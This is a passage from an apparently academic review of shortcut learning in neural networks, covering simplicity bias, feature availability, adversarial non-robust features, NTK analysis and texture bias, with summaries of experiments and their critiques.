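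A third experiment measured how much models relied on associations between gender and profession. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from different seeds, then trained each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. For each of the resulting 100 models, they compared how similar it rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. They then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while the models' scores on the main task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. On a second task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5% and the gender correlation from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found about as wide a range, 0.31 to 0.55, among models of different types.

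These results bear on whether chance or a systematic preference selects the rule. Chance clearly affects how strongly a network relies on a cue, but the direction was systematic, since all the reported gender correlations are positive. Likewise, average accuracy on the pixelated images fell by 56 points, and accuracy varied around that average by only a few points across seeds. Some of the fall must come from detail that pixelation destroys, but chance cannot explain a loss that the networks share. Changing the seed explores only a small part of the rules that fit, as D'Amour and colleagues note, so the range of possible networks is probably wider than these results show.

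### A correlate that holds in every hospital

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" often show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. Testing the network in more hospitals might not reveal the problem, because hospitals everywhere use these tubes. But in an emergency department, the network could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet.

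The tube looks like a core feature if the settings of interest are hospitals, but it is a shortcut if they include patients who have not yet been treated. A list of settings therefore has to cover when, why and where the model will be used.

Some correlations might hold in every setting that matters, including deployment. If every waterbird the network will ever see is on water, the background is not a shortcut in the sense defined above, because using it causes no extra errors. Steinmann and colleagues would still call the correlation spurious, because they judge a feature by its relevance to the task as people intend it. That standard is useful when the reasons for a decision matter in their own right, but we cannot use it to predict where a network will fail.

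### Cues that people cannot see

Changes to a picture that are too faint for people to notice can make a network mislabel it. Researchers call the altered pictures *adversarial examples*. Ilyas and colleagues argued that they arise from cues in the data that do predict the label, whereas many researchers had treated them as a malfunction of the network.

A cue can be both useful and fragile. Imagine pictures of 10,000 pixels whose brightness is random noise with standard deviation 1, except that each pixel is on average 0.02 brighter in cat pictures and 0.02 darker in dog pictures, a difference too small for anyone to see. The average over all the pixels has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label about 97.7% of the time. If someone darkens every pixel of the cat pictures by 0.04, the sign gives the wrong label for 97.7% of them. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature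 *non-robust* if it is useful on ordinary inputs but small changes chosen by an attacker can destroy or reverse its relation to the label.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, they took the training pictures of CIFAR-10, the ten-class collection Zhang and colleagues had used. They altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, a picture of a dog still looked like a dog, but its label might now be "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, where guessing would get 10% right.

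With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% right, against 95.3% after normal training. In a stricter version, each class had one fixed wrong label, so every dog picture might be labeled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes would get nearly every ordinary test picture wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the faint alterations.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that such features are useful for predicting labels in natural data, even though people cannot recognize them. Whether they are spurious again depends on the settings of interest, because their relation to the label holds in new, unaltered pictures from the same source but not in pictures altered by an attack.

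Critics have questioned how much the experiment shows. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that with random wrong labels, the alterations also carried faint traces of robust, visible features. A simple classifier that could use only those features still got 23.5% right when trained on those pictures. With fixed wrong labels it got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so this objection does not undermine that stricter version of the experiment.

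Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised the main objection. He altered pictures so that they fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These alterations fooled a newly trained network 1.7% of the time, against 82.5% for ordinary ones. When he repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels, the new network got only 2.8% of the unaltered test pictures right, against 33.2% with ordinary alterations, because it had learned to attach the wrong labels to the visible shapes. Some adversarial examples therefore contain no useful features and are just errors of one network.

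Nakkiran also considers the formal definition empty. Since any function counts as a feature, we can take a robust feature and change its values just beside the real pictures. The new feature agrees with the old one on all real data, but tiny changes to a picture reverse it, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits features they did not have in mind, and rely on their experiments instead. They reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. The result with fixed wrong labels supports this weaker claim, and Nakkiran's experiment does not contradict it.

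Later work disputes what these features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built training images that contained only robust or only non-robust features. They trained networks on these images with four methods, three of which don't use labels, and compared each network's accuracy with that of one trained on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest result among the four methods was 79.1% of the natural-image accuracy with robust features and 30.7% with non-robust features. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is compatible with non-robust features being predictive of labels, and it suggests that whether a network learns them depends on its inductive bias.

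Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting them overlap, which they call *superposition*. An attacker can disturb one feature by slightly activating many that overlap with it. On this account, the network in the relabelling experiment learned from overlapping combinations of useful features rather than from separate, invisible ones. More overlap made attacks more effective in small artificial networks, but Gorton and Lewis could not vary the overlap directly in a real image network, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

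## What makes one rule simpler than another for a network

The usual explanation of shortcuts assumes that networks tend to learn easy cues, so researchers need an independent measure of how easy a cue is. The most common proposal is that a cue is easier if it gives a simpler rule. Researchers call the tendency of networks to learn simple rules *simplicity bias*. But they measure simplicity in several ways, and a rule that is simple by one measure can be complicated by another.

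### Four measures of simplicity

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) treats a cue as simpler when the boundary between the classes needs fewer linear pieces to get the best possible accuracy from it. When the cue is a single number, each piece is a cut-off. One cut-off is enough if all waterbirds score above 0.5 and all landbirds below, but four are needed if the labels alternate across five bands of scores.

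*Frequency* describes how rapidly the output rises and falls as the input changes. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, break a network's output into waves and average their frequencies, weighting each by its strength:

complexity = Σₖ k·aₖ / Σₖ aₖ,

where aₖ is the strength of the wave with frequency k. An output that consists of one wave of frequency 1 has complexity 1. Adding a wave of frequency 8 that is a quarter as strong raises this to (1 + 2)/1.25 = 2.4.

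*Kolmogorov complexity* is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces a rule's outputs. Suppose a rule labels birds by seven yes/no cues, giving 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs. If the rule uses only the first cue and the inputs are listed in binary order, the outputs are 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which a very short program can print. If coin tosses determine the outputs instead, usually no program is much shorter than the list itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers estimate it by compressing the list of outputs.

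*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write down a rule, and it can also include the bits needed to correct the labels the rule gets wrong. The background rule mislabels 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training photographs, and specifying which ones takes about 1,370 bits. The background rule with its exceptions is shorter than the bird rule if recognizing birds takes over 1,370 bits more than recognizing water. The list of exceptions grows with the dataset, so more data can reverse the ranking.

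Three rules for labelling a number x between 0 and 1 show how far these measures can disagree.

| Label x "waterbird" if | Cut-offs | Frequency | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is above 0.5 | 1 | low | short |
| sin(100x) is positive | 31 | high | short |
| x is above t, a number with 1,000 random digits | 1 | low | over 3,300 bits |

The third rule hardly matters in practice, since rounding t to a few digits changes almost no labels. Rules like the second do matter, because many networks have trouble learning a repeating pattern that people can write down in one line.

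The measures usually agree on the functions that networks produce. Teney and colleagues gave networks random weights and found that frequency, compressibility and a measure based on polynomials were closely correlated. Still, the choice of measure can change a conclusion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, follow a network's output along straight lines between pairs of data points and measure the polynomial degree needed to describe it. Among ResNet18 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 different settings, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. *Sharpness*, a popular alternative that measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly, predicted the gap less well for these networks. For a larger network fine-tuned on ImageNet, its correlation with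 the gap was negative.

### Networks that used one cue out of 250

Shah and colleagues built training data in which every cue predicts the label perfectly and the cues differ only in simplicity. Each example has 50 numbers, and each number is a cue. One cut-off on the first number separates the two classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, or *slabs*, so separating them takes four cut-offs. A random rotation then mixes the numbers, so the network does not receive any cue as a separate input.

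To find out which cues a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some cues across the test examples, breaking their link to the label, and left the others alone. The table gives scores for networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, where 1 means perfect separation of the classes and 0.5 means guessing.

| Simplest cue | Other cues | Score with simplest cue shuffled | Score with all others shuffled |
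|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 49 five-slab cues | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 249 five-slab cues | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab | 49 seven-slab cues | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab | 249 seven-slab cues | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The networks relied entirely on the simplest cue, even when there were 249 others. Whether they used a cue depended on how simple it was relative to the others. They ignored a five-slab cue when a linear one was available but relied on it when the alternatives had seven slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest cue, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so restriction bias cannot explain why networks had ignored the slabs before.

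Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images. They placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, pairing the digit 0 with automobiles in one class and the digit 1 with trucks in the other. Four standard image networks learned the digits and ignored the vehicles, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on those alone.

In a further experiment, the linear cue gave the right label only 95% of the time, while each seven-slab cue was always right. Networks trained on the slabs alone reached 100% accuracy on new examples, but those trained with the linear cue present reached only 94% to 95%. Shuffling all the slabs barely changed that accuracy, while shuffling the linear cue reduced it to chance. Yet these networks had fit between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions to the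 linear cue instead of learning the slabs. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not help.

The background in Waterbirds matches the label 95% of the time, but Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 used both the bird and the background. Complete reliance on one cue may therefore happen only with artificial data, where one cue is much simpler than the other and the difference is clear. The ResNet-50 also had an advantage in recognizing objects because it had already been trained on other photographs. The experiments on artificial data support the premise that networks prefer simple cues, but they cannot show that simple cues are the ones that stop predicting the label in other data, which Shah and colleagues offer as a hypothesis.

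### Simple rules take up more of the parameter space

Networks may favor simple functions for a reason that does not depend on the details of training. Each setting of a network's parameters produces a function, and many settings produce the same one. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls the mapping from settings to functions the *parameter-function map*. If many more settings produce simple functions than complex ones, a search through the settings is more likely to end at a simple function.

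Even in a single unit, some functions come from more parameter settings than others. For example, a unit might output "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and "no" otherwise, where x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and each of w₁, w₂ and b is 1 or −1. Of the eight possible settings, three give the function that always outputs "no" and one gives the function that always outputs "yes", so the output doesn't depend on the inputs in half of the settings. The other four settings each give a different function that does depend on the inputs.

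For larger networks, Valle-Pérez and colleagues used a result from algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of description lengths. Let P(f) be the probability that randomly drawn parameters give the function f, and let K(f) be an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity. The bound is approximately

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a is positive and neither a nor b depends on f. Each additional bit of complexity lowers the ceiling on a function's probability by the same factor. The theory does not prove that a given map is biased, only that a biased map will follow this pattern. Valle-Pérez and colleagues therefore sampled random networks, and they found the exponential decline for several ways of drawing the parameters. Their networks used the *ReLU* activation function: each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

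### Complex functions are far more numerous

An upper bound on the probability of each complex function does not make a simple outcome likely. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability 2^(−aK + b), all of them together have probability

2^K × 2^(−aK + b) = 2^((1 − a)K + b).

When a is below 1, this total grows with K. If a = 1/2, for example, a particular 100-bit function is 2²⁵ times less likely than a particular 50-bit function, but there are 2⁵⁰ times as many 100-bit functions. A random network is therefore 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times more likely to give some 100-bit function than some 50-bit one.

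In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) experimented with ten-layer networks that take seven yes/no inputs, for which there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew 100 million random settings of the weights. They used tanh, an S-shaped activation function, instead of ReLU because the strength of a tanh network's inductive bias depends on how widely the random weights vary.

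With a standard deviation of 1 for the weights, the bias toward simple functions almost exactly cancelled the increase in the number of functions at higher complexity, so each level of complexity was about equally likely. With a standard deviation of 8, the networks mostly produced complex functions. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex ones. The counting objection is therefore logically correct, but whether it applies to a given network depends on how strong the bias is.

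Before training, even the stronger bias only makes simple and complex outcomes about equally likely. Fitting the training data then makes simple rules much more likely than complex ones. Suppose every level of complexity has the same total probability, and a 20-bit rule supplies the labels for 64 inputs. That rule has about 2⁻²⁰ of the probability at its level. A 100-bit rule fits all 64 labels only by luck, with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. The 20-bit rule is therefore 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) times more likely than all the 100-bit rules that fit, combined. The same arithmetic favours shortcuts. If a 20-bit rule and a 40-bit rule both fit every label, the shorter one is about a million times more likely, even if people wanted the network to learn the longer one.

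Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on half of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other half. The network with the stronger bias did much better when the true rule was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Because the researchers changed the bias while keeping the architecture, this is better evidence than earlier work that the bias causes good generalization. The strongly biased network typically learned a rule simpler than the true one, while the weakly biased network typically learned a more complex one.

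### Colour before shape

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these ideas predict which cue a network will use. The training pictures showed simple figures whose colour, scale, shape and orientation each indicated the label perfectly. In the test pictures the cues conflicted, so a network that relied on colour would label a small blue triangle differently from one that relied on shape.

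A fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, each trained from ten random starting points, all relied mainly on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer followed colour almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the other cues. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. Without the colour cue, scale became the main cue. The results varied little with the starting point, which is strong evidence that a shared preference, rather than chance, determined the choice of cue.

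Scimeca and colleagues estimated the complexity of each cue by looking for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn the cue's labels with less than 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This ranking matches the order in which networks prefer the cues when several are available, although the measurement did not use those preferences. The measurement does depend on the type of network, so it shows only what is simple for a ResNet.

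They also took networks that each used a particular cue, changed their weights by a random amount and trained them again. Networks that used colour still used it after large changes, while networks that used another cue gradually switched to colour as the changes grew. This suggests that colour rules occupy a much larger region of the parameter space. However, shape ranked ahead of scale on this test, whereas ResNet20 used scale before shape.

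On photographs of faces, all three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though the preference was weaker on these images. None of the three cues accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy when all the cues agreed, so the networks had probably found another cue the researchers had not labelled.

### Random search against gradient descent

If simple rules fill most of the parameter space, gradient descent may contribute little to a network's preference for them. The *volume hypothesis* is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more space than those that do not. If so, almost any method of fitting the data would produce a network that generalizes well. Early tests conflicted. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fit its training data, and these networks generalized worse than ones trained by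 gradient descent. Yang and colleagues estimated volumes with methods from physics and found that typical fits generalized about as well as trained networks, or better.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the first group had used at most 32 training examples and the second far more, and they studied the range in between. They used small image networks in which every weight is 1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, which allows 2^75,958 possible settings. To estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and favours combinations it has rarely visited. The estimate for a combination is raised each time the walk visits it, and once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to correct.

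The table shows results for the smallest network on two ten-class image datasets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). "Typical fit" is the most common test accuracy among settings that make no training errors. Random guessing gets 10% right.

| Pictures | Training examples | Typical fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
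| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

These results support part of the volume hypothesis. A random setting of the weights that fits 600 digits classifies 75% of new ones correctly, without gradient descent. But gradient descent does much better, especially when data are scarce, so volume alone does not explain why trained networks generalize. The gap between gradient descent and random sampling usually shrank with more data, but for a deeper network on digits it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. It is unclear how far the results extend to large networks with ordinary weights.

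Pakman and colleagues also argue that volume cannot be a basic explanation, because whether a region of parameter space "generalizes well" depends on the test data. They regard the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias. The dependence on test data matters for shortcuts because their tests were all in-distribution. In the experiment of Scimeca and colleagues, the abundant solutions were those that relied on colour, which would fail wherever colour stopped indicating the label.

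### Simplicity bias depends on the design

Teney and colleagues compared random networks with different components and concluded that simplicity bias is not a general property of neural networks. ReLU networks produced low-frequency functions at every depth and weight size they tried. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose sharply as the networks got deeper or the weights larger. Two common components reduced complexity: residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer, and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. The number of units per layer did not affect complexity.

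They also designed a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless, so removing the preference for low frequencies is not a remedy by itself.

The bias of an untrained network also predicted what it would learn. In one task, the label depended on the remainder after dividing a sum by 10, 7 or 4, and smaller divisors gave higher frequencies. A ReLU network could fit the training data in all three versions, but it generalized only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions after the researchers tuned the complexity those networks were biased toward.

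In another task, a band of colour appeared beside a handwritten digit, and both indicated the label. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour. Raising the complexity they were biased towards to a medium level made them better at using the digit, but raising it further made them worse again. The training data stayed the same, so the experiment is direct evidence that an architecture's bias affects which cue a network uses.

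In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned the activation function. They trained a network with a fixed activation, measured its accuracy on held-out data, adjusted the shape of the activation to improve that accuracy, and repeated this with fresh starting weights. For image classification, the result barely improved on ReLU, and when the search started from ReLU it ended at a smooth curve much like *GELU*, a widely used variant. Learned activations helped more on other tasks, closing the gap between neural networks and decision trees across 16 datasets of tabular records and making networks learn addition with remainders about ten times faster. On the tasks where learned activations helped, the networks that used them generally computed more complex functions.

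They also used pictures that joined a digit to a photograph, similar to those of Shah and colleagues. A ReLU network relied on the digits and did no better than chance on the photographs. An activation function learned for the photographs shifted reliance towards them, but with enough training the network again relied mainly on the digits, the simpler cue. To learn that activation function, they needed held-out pictures in which only the photograph indicated the label, because the ambiguous training pictures could not show which way to adjust the bias.

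### The dispute over Occam's razor

Many researchers describe simplicity bias as a form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this description gets its credibility from a result about a different kind of simplicity. Classical theory proves that a learner's training error is a good guide to its error on new cases if its *class* of rules is simple, meaning that the class cannot fit arbitrary labels. The new accounts concern the simplicity of *individual* rules, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects that kind of simplicity to generalization.

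They doubt that such a theorem is likely, because a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. A language with a word for "webbed feet" and none for "water" makes the bird rule short and the background rule long. Changing the programming language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can exceed the difference in complexity between two rules. Counting parameters does not help either. The family of curves sin(αx) has one parameter, yet it can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way.

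The theorem Wilson relies on does apply to individual rules, and it gives better guarantees to rules with larger weights. But someone has to choose the weights, so these guarantees depend on an assumption about the task, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. In the earlier Waterbirds calculation, the background rule had the larger weight and so the better guarantee. If we swap the two weights, the guaranteed error rates become about 32% for the background rule and 9% for the bird rule. The theorem holds either way, so we can't use it to decide which rule should have the larger weight.

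The experiments fill part of this gap. Mingard and colleagues showed that a strong simplicity bias helps when the true rule is simple, and the success of networks on real images suggests that something similar holds there. But as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, it is circular to infer from this success that the world is simple and then use that simplicity to explain the success. They consider two other explanations. People may collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, or simplicity may be a good assumption only in particular domains. The learned activations support the second explanation, since ReLU was close to the best choice for classifying images but much worse for some other tasks. If the first is right, a pattern that comes from how people collected the data, such as the hospital markers on chest X-rays, may disappear when someone else collects them.

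*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues for the opposite of Occam's razor on hard problems. Vision took millions of years to evolve, and engineers have worked on it for decades, so it probably has no trivial solution. If a very simple rule appears to work, even on held-out data, it is probably a shortcut. This fits the evidence that simplicity bias helps in-distribution, because shortcuts also pass in-distribution tests. The argument is weaker as general advice, since some tasks that look hard have easy solutions.

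Simplicity also doesn't explain all of a network's preferences. In the earlier linear model, webbed feet and water each separate the classes with a single cut-off, so the two rules are about equally simple by all four measures. Gradient descent still favoured water because that cue was larger. The cues differed in *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract and use a cue.

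## Why an easily extracted cue can beat a more reliable one

A cue's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the training label. In photographs, cues can differ in availability (how easily a network can extract them) without differing in simplicity. "There is a lake" may be no simpler a rule than "there is a duck", but the lake may fill most of the picture and the duck only a small part. Shah and colleagues found that networks sometimes chose a simple cue over more reliable but complicated ones. Networks could also choose a more available cue over a more reliable one, even when neither rule is simpler.

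### Two hidden cues

To test this, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated data in which they could set the predictivity and availability of each cue separately. Every example has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a potential shortcut zₛ and a core cue z_c. Each number equals yμ plus random noise with standard deviation 1, so its sign usually matches the label. If μ is 1.28, the sign is right 90% of the time, and if μ is 1.04, it is right 85% of the time. The network never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

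x = αₛwₛzₛ + α_c w_c z_c,

where wₛ and w_c are random directions of length 1. The *amplification* α sets how strongly a cue affects the input. If αₛ is 64 times α_c, the shortcut dominates the input but is no better a guide to the label, and one straight cut through the data still separates the classes by either cue. Amplification therefore changes availability while leaving predictivity and simplicity alone.

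The second way to change availability is *nesting*. Hermann and colleagues passed a cue through several random tanh layers before adding it to the input, so the network had to undo those layers to recover it. Nesting makes the rule the network must learn more complicated, so availability partly overlaps with simplicity.

A network that uses the shortcut is not necessarily making a mistake, because both cues carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier. They tested both on a grid of 900 points that covers all combinations of the two cues. If Aₛ and A_c are the shares of points where a classifier's answer matches the sign of each cue, their measure amounts to

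reliance = |2Aₛ − 1| − |2A_c − 1|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier.

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core cue, and 0 for one that uses both equally. The noise in the two cues usually had a correlation of 0.6, though correlations of 0.4 and 0.8 gave similar results. With a correlation of 0.6 and predictivities of 85% for the shortcut and 90% for the core cue, the best classifier gives the core cue about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut, and its reliance is about −0.67.

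The main experiments trained eight-layer networks, with 128 units per layer, on 3,200 examples and averaged the results over ten runs. When both cues were 90% predictive, the networks preferred the amplified one. When the shortcut was only 85% predictive but was amplified 64 times more than the other cue, they still relied on it more than the best classifier would. Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override predictivity.

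A positive bias shows that a network relies on the shortcut too much, but not that it relies on the shortcut more than on the core cue. When the shortcut is 85% predictive and the core cue is 90% predictive, the bias must exceed about 0.67 before the network follows the shortcut more. One network that Hermann and colleagues plot as an example had a bias of 0.53. At these predictivities, that would mean the network had lost most of its proper preference for the core cue but still relied on it more than on the shortcut.

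When the 85% shortcut was amplified 64 times, deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Networks with one hidden layer showed little bias with linear units but a clear bias with ReLU or tanh units. In the nesting experiment, with both cues equally amplified, networks relied more on the cue that had passed through fewer layers.

All these networks can represent the best rule, which is a linear boundary, so restriction bias cannot explain these results. The linear network can represent only linear boundaries, and this restriction seems to keep it from favoring the more available cue. Adding nonlinear units weakens the restriction bias and introduces a preference for that cue. A "low-bias" network can therefore do worse than a restricted one even when both can represent the best rule.

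### Larger objects and duller backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues then generated pictures of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape depending on one of the two hidden numbers. They made the circle up to five times as large as the square and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour even if it was the less reliable cue.

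One experiment on natural images used Waterbirds photographs in which the kind of bird matched the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on test photographs where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they conflicted. The best possible classifier's accuracy would have changed much less. Photographs of celebrities gave a similar result, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other cue.

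This comparison alone does not prove that the background is more available than the bird. The best classifier is given the type of bird in each photograph, while the network has to learn to recognize birds from about 1,200 photographs. If the network recognizes birds poorly, the bird is in effect a noisy cue, and relying on the background is partly sensible.

Changing the background itself gives better evidence, because the researchers chose the changes in advance and did not have to infer availability from the cue the network ended up using. Removing patches of the background, taking out its colour, blurring it or adding noise made networks classify more of the conflicting photographs by the bird. Enlarging the bird had the same effect, but this both hides some of the background and makes the bird easier to see. The changes also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only a new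 final layer trained.

### What a very wide network learns fastest

A training step that corrects the output for one photograph also changes the outputs for others, because all the outputs depend on the same weights. The *neural tangent kernel*, K(x, x′), measures how strongly training on x′ affects the output for x. It is the sum, over all the weights, of the slope of one output with respect to each weight times the slope of the other. If two photographs both show lakes, K may be large, so training on one also substantially changes the output for the other.

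In a network with extremely wide layers, K hardly changes during training, so the equations that describe training are simple enough to solve. The solution splits the labels into patterns called *eigenfunctions*, each with a number λ, its *eigenvalue*. With squared error, the remaining error in a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. The network therefore learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

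Suppose the linear model with feet and water is trained on one photograph for each of the four combinations of cues, with the feet coded as ±1 and the water as ±2. Then K(x, x′) = x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, and the eigenvalues are 16 for the pattern "water or no water" and 4 for "webbed feet or not". By the time the model has reduced its error on labels that follow the water to 1% of its initial value, its error on labels that follow the feet would still be at 32%.

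But a model can learn a cue sooner without relying on it in the end. If the labels of these four photographs depend only on the feet, the linear model finishes with a weight of 1 on the feet and 0 on the water, however large the water cue is. The earlier linear model gave more weight to water because the two cues always agreed in its training photographs. Once the data determine the best weights, doubling the size of a cue only halves the weight it needs. Linear models can still take shortcuts for other reasons.

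Hermann and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks with two layers. They assume that the examples of each class lie close together. A linear network then has only one pattern with an eigenvalue above zero. Making a cue more available can change the overall size of the network's output but not its shape, so the network is equally sensitive to both cues. A ReLU network has two such patterns, and rescaling a cue changes how they mix. The difference in its sensitivity to the cues has the same sign as

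a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

where a is a cue's availability and μ measures its predictivity, as before. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product aμ. For an 85% cue against a 90% cue, the less reliable one wins once it is about 1.24 times as available.

The theorem shows the direction of the bias but little about its size. The sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative with respect to a cue's scale, so small changes in scale have a tiny effect. Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but their proof covers only one kind of nonlinear unit in very wide two-layer networks, and it replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

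Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, question the assumption that examples lie close together, because real photographs of the same class vary widely. In their linear model, patterns shared by many training examples have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. These patterns also have more influence on the network's output after training, but only if the examples within each cluster are spread out.

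They also propose a way to measure availability in real images. For a list g of possible labels, written as 1 and −1, they compute

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

where K is the kernel for all pairs of training images. The score is high when the labels match the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In the example with four photographs, it is 0.97 for labels that follow the water and 0.24 for labels that follow the feet.

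Using a ResNet-18, Lim and colleagues measured higher availability for the shortcut labels than for the true labels on Waterbirds and a set of celebrity faces. But they found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the result cannot show that availability predicts which cue a network will use. In a separate test that avoids this problem, they placed a patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits and enlarged it from one pixel to seven by seven. The patch's availability rose with its size, as Hermann and colleagues' account would suggest.

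The measure can also miss a weaker shortcut when a very strong one is present. Making a cue larger can raise its eigenvalue while lowering its weight in the final output, so the kernel better predicts how fast a network learns a cue than how much the network relies on it afterwards.

### Texture against shape

The best-known example of a network apparently preferring the wrong cue is texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used *style transfer*, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures whose texture and shape conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

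People chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The rate was much lower for the four convolutional networks (CNNs) in the main comparison, all trained on ImageNet: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

ResNet-50 can represent shape well enough to use it. Geirhos and colleagues redrew the ImageNet training pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. In ordinary ImageNet pictures, however, local patterns predict the label well. A network that could use only patches of nine by nine pixels, without information about their arrangement, had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of the ordinary pictures, but only 10.0% of the redrawn ones. The preference for texture therefore arises at least partly because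 texture predicts the label.

Texture does not seem to be easier to learn than shape in general. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify images by either shape or texture when the two conflicted. In one dataset, each image showed a large letter (the shape) made of many small copies of another letter (the texture). Both AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it faster and from fewer examples.

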